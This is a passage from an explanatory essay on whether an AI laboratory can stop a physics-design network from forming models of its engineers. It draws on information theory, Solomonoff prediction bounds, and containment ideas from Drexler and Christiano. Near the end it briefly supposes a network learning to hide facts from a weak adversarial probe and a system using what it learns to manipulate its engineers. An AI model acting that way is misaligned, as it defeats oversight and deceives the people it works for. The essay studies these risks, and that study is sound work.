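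Rice's theorem applies only to a program's behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* notes that algorithms can decide properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states. The theorem therefore doesn't stop the inspectors from establishing that the weights encode no facts about people, since that is a claim about a description. It does apply to the claim that the system will never learn to predict people, which is about behaviour.

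Real systems also have limited memory and precision, which can make a question decidable. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given transformer accepts at least one input. An algorithm can decide this if the input's length is limited, or if the transformer belongs to a broad class that uses fixed-width arithmetic, as real hardware does.

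An algorithm may still take far too long to run. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied an idealised transformer in which each attention head selects a single token. They proved that such a transformer can count up to 2^(2ᴺ) while its size grows only moderately with N, so the shortest input it accepts can be roughly that long. For N = 6, this is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion tokens. Inspectors would never find such an input by trial and error, but a system that can read only 100,000 tokens would never receive one.

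These are worst cases. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about general guarantees but accepts that worst cases don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. For the physics network, the practical obstacle is that the best existing proofs about whole transformers cover networks with thousands of weights, not billions.

### A limit on information

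One guarantee holds for every network, so the inspectors can use it without understanding how theirs works. Let H be some fact about the engineers, C the whole correspondence, and R the system's running state. The system computes R from C with fixed weights. By a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality,

I(H; R) ≤ I(H; C)

where I is mutual information, the quantity that Kumar and Garrabrant used in their argument about audits. Processing can't add information about H, much as enlarging a blurred photograph can't recover a number plate that the camera failed to capture. The information in the correspondence splits into a part that the running state keeps and a part that it loses:

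I(H; C) = I(H; R) + I(H; C | R)

The last term is what the correspondence could still reveal to someone who already knew the running state. It can't be negative, so the inequality follows. Random numbers don't change this, as long as they are unrelated to the engineers.

If the weights contain no information about people, anything the running state contains about H must have come from the correspondence. But I(H; C) has to measure what the correspondence reveals to a reader who also has the weights. Suppose the weights happened to contain the key to a code, and an engineer wrote her letters in that code. Neither the letters nor the key alone would reveal anything about her, but together they would reveal everything she wrote.

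Suppose an engineer may or may not have each of four traits: she reads only the summary, wants a plot on the first page, distrusts figures without error bars, and prefers thick brackets. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles. If they are equally likely, identifying hers takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so no system, however capable, can guarantee identifying her profile from fewer than four answers.

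Now suppose that each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. The most information it can carry is

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.278 bits

Since 4 / 0.278 is about 14.4, it takes at least 15 answers to supply 4 bits. In practice, a system will need more. If it asks about each trait five times and takes the majority answer, it will identify the whole profile 79% of the time, using 20 answers. If it asks nine times, it will succeed 92% of the time, using 36. Both totals are below the forty verdicts, although a verdict on a whole design rarely gives a clear answer about a single trait.

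Free text can carry far more information. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token can carry up to log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so 5,000 tokens a day could carry up to about 78,000 bits. Most of those would be about brackets, but only 4 bits have to be about the engineer. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for very short or restricted exchanges. If the engineers could reply only "accepted" or "rejected", forty replies could carry at most 40 bits about them.

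The inequality's limit also doesn't depend on how well a system uses the information. It is the same for two networks that receive the same letters, even if one works out the engineer's profile and the other learns nothing. The example assumes that the system knows which answers go with which traits. The physics network would need additional information from the correspondence to learn this.

### Why the premise is hard to establish

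If the weights do carry some information about people, the inequality becomes

I(H; R) ≤ I(H; W) + I(H; C | W)

where W stands for the weights, and the last term is what the correspondence reveals to a reader who has them. So one bit about people in the weights raises the limit by one bit. Some information is likely to get in, because people choose the tasks and the training settings.

The inspectors can't rule this out by examining the weights. Mutual information depends on how the weights would have differed if the people had been different, and the inspectors have only one set of weights. A weight of 0.73 looks the same whether it reflects the stiffness of steel or a technician's taste in test cases. To support the premise behind the most general guarantee available, they would have to study how the laboratory produced its data and chose its settings, because the file doesn't record that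 history.

### What counts as a human model?

Any guarantee that a network won't come to contain a human model also needs an exact definition of property P, and researchers have not agreed on one.

Mutual information is too broad to define a model of a person. The engineers' letters carry at least as much information about the engineers as anything a system could compute from the letters. By this definition, the unread letters would be at least as good a model of the engineers as any the system could form from them.

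A more promising measure is usable information, which counts only what a limited decoder, such as a linear probe, can extract. Unlike mutual information, it can increase with processing. Suppose a system reads a hundred letters and works out that an engineer skims reports. A simple probe might detect this in the system's running state, even if the same probe finds nothing in the letters. The inspectors could then define a system as having a model of her if a simple probe predicts her behaviour better from the running state than from the letters.

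Balcells and colleagues ran a similar test by fitting probes to the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to hidden states. They could calculate the right probabilities because they knew exactly how each source worked. Nobody can do this for an engineer, so the inspectors would have to choose which of her actions to predict and how complex the probe could be. Different choices could give different answers about the same system.

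Compact proofs suggest another possible definition of what it means for a network to represent beliefs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a guaranteed level of performance. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, so inspectors could compare an explanation that refers to people's beliefs with an equally long one that doesn't. If the first gave a tighter guarantee, that would be some evidence that the network represents beliefs. Nobody seems to have tried this, and for now it would work only on very small networks.

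Any definition of a human model must also specify whether a model of people's habits counts. If it does, a network that has learned from electricity records that demand rises on weekday mornings already has a human model.

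## Must general learning ability itself be limited?

One argument for limiting the learner itself is that people are one regular source of data among many, so a system that can learn from every regular source will learn from people too. For example, a network that forecasts electricity demand treats the rise on weekday mornings much as it would treat a rise in temperature after sunrise. Both are regularities in a series of numbers, and nothing in the numbers shows that people caused the rise in demand. Ray Solomonoff's general theory of prediction, developed in the 1960s, supplies the mathematics that makes the argument exact.

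### A learner that is good at every source

In Solomonoff's theory, a source produces a stream of bits, and some program can calculate the probability of each bit from the bits before it. The source's complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest such program. Solomonoff's ideal learner takes a weighted average of the predictions of all possible programs. It initially gives a program of K bits a weight of about 2^(−K), then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the data well.

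Marcus Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's limit on how far this learner can stray from the truth:

total expected squared error ≤ K × ln 2 / 2

The error on each bit is the difference between the learner's probability and the true one, and the total error covers the whole stream, however long.

The proof has two steps. First, the true source makes up a share of about 2^(−K) of the average, so the average gives any stream at least 2^(−K) times its true probability. The learner therefore needs at most K more bits to encode the stream than a predictor that knew the source from the start. Second, those extra bits limit the learner's errors. If the true probability of a 1 is y and the learner predicts z, the expected extra length needed to encode the next bit is at least 2(y − z)² nats, where one bit is ln 2 nats. For example, if y = 0.7 and z = 0.5, this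 minimum is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, and the actual extra length is 0.082. The extra lengths add up to at most K × ln 2 nats, so the squared errors add up to at most half of that.

Nobody knows K for a team of engineers, but suppose it is one million. The squared errors then total at most about 347,000. Over a billion bits, they average at most 0.00035 per bit, a typical error of about two percentage points.

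The engineers write much less than a billion bits, at roughly 80,000 a day. For the first 17 days, the limit is no better than the error from always answering 50%, which is at most 0.25 per bit when squared. After a year of 250 working days, the average squared error is at most 0.017, a typical error of about 13 percentage points. A learner that had already studied physics might do better, because its limit would depend roughly on how much extra program is needed to describe the engineers, given what it has already seen.

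The limit also includes a constant that depends on the programming language. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a figure twice as large because it counts the errors on 0 and on 1 separately.)

No computer can run the ideal learner. Calculating the average exactly would require determining whether each program will eventually print something that matches the data or run forever without doing so. No algorithm can do that for every program, so a computer can only approximate the average.

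Data about what people do also tends to be mixed with other data. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) consider streams in which only some of the bits follow a pattern. In one example, every second bit repeats the bit before it and the rest are arbitrary. The ideal learner's error on the predictable bits still shrinks to zero, but the limit on its total squared error grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern. For a 40-bit program, a limit of around 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, would guarantee nothing within an engineer's lifetime. They prove a much better limit for patterns that sort everything so far into two classes, provided that the program runs within a time limit fixed in advance. A verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" could be such a pattern.

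### Blind spots in real learners

Trained networks only approximate an ideal learner, and the approximation can matter most for unusual sources. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, assume that each training stream comes from a source drawn at random, and that a particular source has probability w. The best predictor for such training is an average of the sources, weighted by these probabilities. Let η be the number of extra bits that a trained network needs for a typical training stream, compared with this best predictor. The network's total squared error on the particular source can then be as large as roughly

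log₂(1/w) + η/w

and, apart from a constant factor, no larger. If w is one in a million and η is a hundredth of a bit, the first term is about 20 and the second is 10,000. Yet if we average over all the sources in proportion to how often training draws them, the same imperfection adds less than 0.01 to the total error. (Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, then checked and revised them.)

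Their proof modifies a predictor so that, after an opening that occurs in one training stream in a million, its next 10,000 predictions are all 50/50. This adds at most 10,000 bits of loss when the opening occurs, or a hundredth of a bit per stream on average. But if a source always starts with that opening, the predictor will always give 50/50 odds for the 10,000 predictions that follow.

For the physics network, the opening could be an engineer's first letter. The network could therefore do almost perfectly on physics and still be unable to learn from people, as the laboratory wants. But training won't necessarily produce this inability. The proof concerns the worst predictor with a given average loss, and another network with the same loss might learn from the letters quite easily. To create the inability on purpose, the laboratory would have to anticipate every way a person's message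 might begin.

### What a small learner must miss

The results so far limit how badly a learner can do. A laboratory that wants to keep models of people out of an AI needs the opposite, a guarantee that a learner will fail at something. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved such a result. If a computable predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, meaning that it eventually stops making mistakes on each one, then the predictor must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

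The idea of the proof can be illustrated with an engineer who runs her own copy of the system before each verdict to see what it predicts, and then does the opposite. The system will be wrong every time, however much of her behaviour it has observed. Her behaviour can be fully described by the system's program plus a short instruction to reverse its answers. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. If a predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, the sequence it fails on must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n.

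A predictor of roughly that size is also enough. Legg describes one that learns every sequence of complexity up to one million, and its length is about 1,000,041 bits plus a fixed constant.

A laboratory can therefore guarantee that a network will miss something by keeping it small. A network of 62,500 weights, at 16 bits each, takes up one million bits, so there must be a sequence of about that complexity that it can never learn. In the proof, the contrary engineer produces this sequence, but a thermostat could also produce one if it contained a copy of the network and did the opposite of what the copy predicted. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish between sequences produced by people and those produced by other physical systems.

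Other results in Legg's paper suggest that a size limit would be a poor way to exclude people. A tiny predictor that always answers 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that begins with a million random bits and then continues with zeros forever. More importantly, with unlimited computing time, one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol, except for a few early ones, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. It runs all programs of up to n bits for a limited time and copies the first one that matches the data so far. At the thousandth symbol, 2ⁿ is a number with more than 300 digits. Engineers and laboratory instruments presumably both produce their data in fewer steps than that, so the predictor could learn either.

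A limit on computing time as well as size would exclude the sources that take the most computation to predict. Those might be people with complicated beliefs, but they might also be turbulent fluids. The engineers' simplest habits, such as wanting a plot on the first page, would be among the last things it excluded.

Certifying general learning ability is hard too. Legg proved that, beyond some n, a given consistent system of axioms cannot prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even if it does. He estimated that this starts at an n of around 1,000. Inspectors could much more easily show that a predictor is not universal, since it can't learn its contrary sequence. But every predictor has such a sequence, so this would give them no information about the one they are inspecting.

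### Choosing what a learner can handle

Perhaps the laboratory could choose the sources directly. In *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to arbitrary classes of source, and for some of these classes a computer can run a version of the method. Bloem uses the same idea to justify training on random computations. A learner that averages over a class C will, in the long run, predict any source in C about as well as a predictor that knew the source, but this guarantee does not cover sources outside C. The class can be narrow, or as broad as all programs that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

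Could C include physics and leave out people? The difficulty is that the inequality behind the method holds for all data, whatever produced them. For every member c of the class,

probability from the average ≥ (starting weight of c) × (probability from c)

If a rule that belongs in C because of physics happens to fit what people do, the learner will use it. For example, suppose C contains a rule for materials that crack above a certain load, under which an outcome flips when a quantity crosses a threshold, with 10% exceptions. Its starting weight is one in a thousand. Suppose also that engineers' verdicts on safety margins follow the same rule in 36 cases out of 40. Encoding those verdicts takes about 19 bits with the rule, at most about 29 with the learner's weighted average of the rules in C, and 40 with guessing. The learner therefore predicts the engineers better than chance, even though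 C contains no model of them.

To prevent this, the laboratory would have to remove every rule that fits any of the engineers' habits. It might have more success with beliefs. A class that excludes sources acting on out-of-date information would probably be bad at predicting an engineer who wrongly thinks a bracket has passed its test. It would also be bad at predicting a thermostat with a stuck sensor, which may be an acceptable loss.

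### How training changes learning ability

In practice, a laboratory chooses training data rather than a class of sources, and experiments on small transformers show how much the data matter. Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained networks to fit linear functions from examples in the context, and varied how many functions they used in training. With only a few, the networks behaved as if every new function were one of those from training. With enough variety (more than 10,000 functions in the main experiments), the networks could fit new functions almost as well as the standard statistical method.

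Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning can also fade. Their networks had to label images, and could either copy the label from an example in the context or recall it from training. The networks first learned to use the context, but as training continued they shifted to recall, even though their overall performance was still improving. Penalising large weights helped preserve in-context learning.

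Wurgaft and colleagues later saw both effects in their urn networks. Li and Teng's theory also covers whole families of sources. If a family makes up a fraction λ of training, the average error on that family exceeds that of an ideal predictor for it by at most the order of log₂(1/λ) + η/λ. If η is a hundredth of a bit, raising the family's share from one in a million to one in a hundred lowers this figure from about 10,020 to less than 8.

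Li and Teng present this as a reason to add synthetic examples of important but rare tasks. A laboratory could do the opposite and remove examples of thermostats and anything else that responds to messages or pursues a set value. The network would then not be guaranteed to learn about such things, but it still might.

The laboratory could also train the network on the same materials until it recalls their properties instead of inferring them from readings, but the network would then do badly with a new alloy. The laboratory might instead be able to withhold practice at modelling agents while keeping plenty of variety in the physics, because in Weis and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without varied partners didn't learn to infer a partner's strategy.

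### Five measures compared

Besides changing the training, a laboratory can restrict what the system receives during use.

| Measure | What it blocks | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower training | Learning from sources unlike those in training | Skill with unfamiliar materials and instruments | Habits that resemble physical patterns |
| Shorter context with resets | Slow accumulation of evidence about a person | Long projects and lessons from earlier designs | Whatever a single session reveals, and traces in saved work |
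| Filtered inputs | Names, explanations and conversation | Corrections that are hard to express in a fixed form | The verdicts themselves |
| Selective suppression | Use of the kinds of human material covered in the extra training | Some exposure to human material, and perhaps some skill at physics | Kinds of human material that the extra training missed |
| No contact with people | Replies from users | Human correction during use | Traces of people in the tasks |

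A shorter context won't keep the system from learning about the engineers while still letting it learn about the alloy, because there are forty alloy readings and forty verdicts from the engineers. But the readings might arrive in an afternoon, while the verdicts take six weeks. If the laboratory restarts the system from the same saved state every morning, the system can still use all the readings but will usually have only one or two verdicts. By the information bound, two one-word verdicts carry at most two bits about the engineers, while identifying which two of ten features the engineers require takes about 5.5 bits.

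In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Eric Drexler (2015) recommended restarts of this kind so that a system wouldn't carry information from one task to the next. He also mentioned a more relaxed policy that would let the system keep its results in a standard form, such as theorems, circuits and mechanical designs. In the engineers' case, that policy could undo much of the benefit of restarting. If half of all drafts have a plot on the first page, the probability that ten saved designs would all have one by chance is only 1 in 1,024. If the laboratory saved only accepted designs and all ten had a plot there, the system could infer the preference for plots from its own archive.

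Drexler also suggests narrow interfaces, through which the system would receive tasks and return results only as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. The report's main example, according to its publisher, the Future of Humanity Institute, is an architecture for conversational engineering design, which is close to the engineers' case. A separate component would talk to the users in a restricted part of ordinary language and translate their requests for the design system. Only the translator would receive the users' letters, and it would probably need some model of the people it was talking to.

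A filter can make even the verdicts less informative. Suppose one engineer accepts only thick brackets, another accepts only thin ones, and they review equal numbers of each. A bracket's thickness predicts every verdict if the engineers' names are attached, but without the names, thick and thin brackets each have a 50% chance of acceptance. If the engineers work on alternate days, the dates will still show who reviewed each bracket.

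Filters and resets work better together, because a filter limits how much information each message can carry and a reset limits how many messages the system has at once. If the engineers write freely, resetting the system every morning does little to stop it from learning about them during the day.

Selective suppression is meant to stop the system from using information it has already received. Circuit breaking can do this, but only with training on the unwanted topic. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has discussed a different approach, in which a network trains against an adversary that tries to extract facts about people from its intermediate states. This works only if the adversary lacks the facts and can't obtain them independently. The laboratory could limit the adversary's time and computing power, but the network might then learn to hide the facts only well enough to defeat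 a weak adversary.

Avoiding all contact would require a simulator to score the designs. The engineers would still choose the problems, so if they set the same one again with a lower weight limit, a system that remembered the first version could infer that somebody had found its bracket too heavy. The simulator would also give a passing score to a design that met the specification but that no engineer would want to build. The engineers might notice the flaw, but they would have no way to tell the system.

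### What to limit, if anything

None of the researchers discussed here proposes weakening general learning ability overall. Drexler comes closest, but his 2015 proposal starts with a learner that is as general as possible. A capable AI would rewrite an existing system as the smallest program that could still learn a broad range of subjects. Vocabulary takes up space and is easy to teach later, so the smallest program would leave it out. Infants show that general learning doesn't require a vocabulary at the start, and no learner could work out the words of Chinese from sources unrelated to language. The laboratory would then teach specialised subjects to copies of the program and record everything the copies received.

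Drexler relies mainly on limiting information. He argues that if contingent knowledge is missing at the start, suitable limits on the inputs can keep it out. He would limit learning only at the end, when a second round of compression could remove a finished specialist's ability to learn. Removing it might suit a system that designs brackets from established physics. A specialist for new alloys would be much less useful without that ability, although a laboratory could train a new one for each alloy.

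Drexler acknowledged that limiting a system's information doesn't always have predictable effects, because the system can infer things that nobody told it. He thought the scope for inference would sometimes be clear, but could be "extraordinarily hard to judge" when the system has samples of informal knowledge about the world. The engineers' letters are samples of this kind.

Drexler later put these ideas into a larger proposal, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which pictures advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. He argues that the distinction between learning and competence is crucial to controlling AI, and that limits on information and resources at a system's boundaries constrain what it can do. But he also argues that a system can stay focused on its task without any limit on its knowledge of the world, and he expects AI services to use strong models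 of what people approve and disapprove of. So he would limit information where that is useful, but he doesn't require AI systems to be ignorant of people.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument for leaving out models of people is about what a system contains, and they didn't conclude from it that a system should be bad at learning. They hoped researchers would try concrete approaches rather than develop theory.

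Christiano considered hiding information about people in 2021 and decided against it for the time being. He worried that a system trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly, if prediction was easier to learn. If the system knew nothing about people, prediction would be harder, and the system might learn to answer honestly. But he expected it to pick up some information anyway, because anything people have made reveals something about how they think. Training on questions and answers might also be enough by itself for the system to work out how people understand the world.

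He also objected more generally that if a system is safe only because certain facts are hidden from it, those facts become harder to hide as the system becomes more capable. He compared relying on hidden facts to security through obscurity, the practice of protecting a computer system by keeping its design secret. He preferred methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training, but said he might return to hiding information if other approaches failed.

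Christiano's objection applies more strongly to some measures than to others. Narrower training relies on the system being unable to work something out, so it becomes less reliable as learners improve. A strict limit on information doesn't have this weakness, because if only two bits about an engineer get through before each reset, a more capable learner still has only two bits. But the laboratory has to count every channel, including the choice of tasks, the dates and the archive of accepted designs, and a more capable learner will find uses for channels the laboratory overlooked.

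A laboratory that accepts human models doesn't have to control all those channels. Its engineers can also explain what they want, and keep the human oversight that Shah valued. But the laboratory then needs a way to know that the system isn't using what it learns to manipulate the engineers, and Garrabrant saw no hope of finding this out by inspecting the network.
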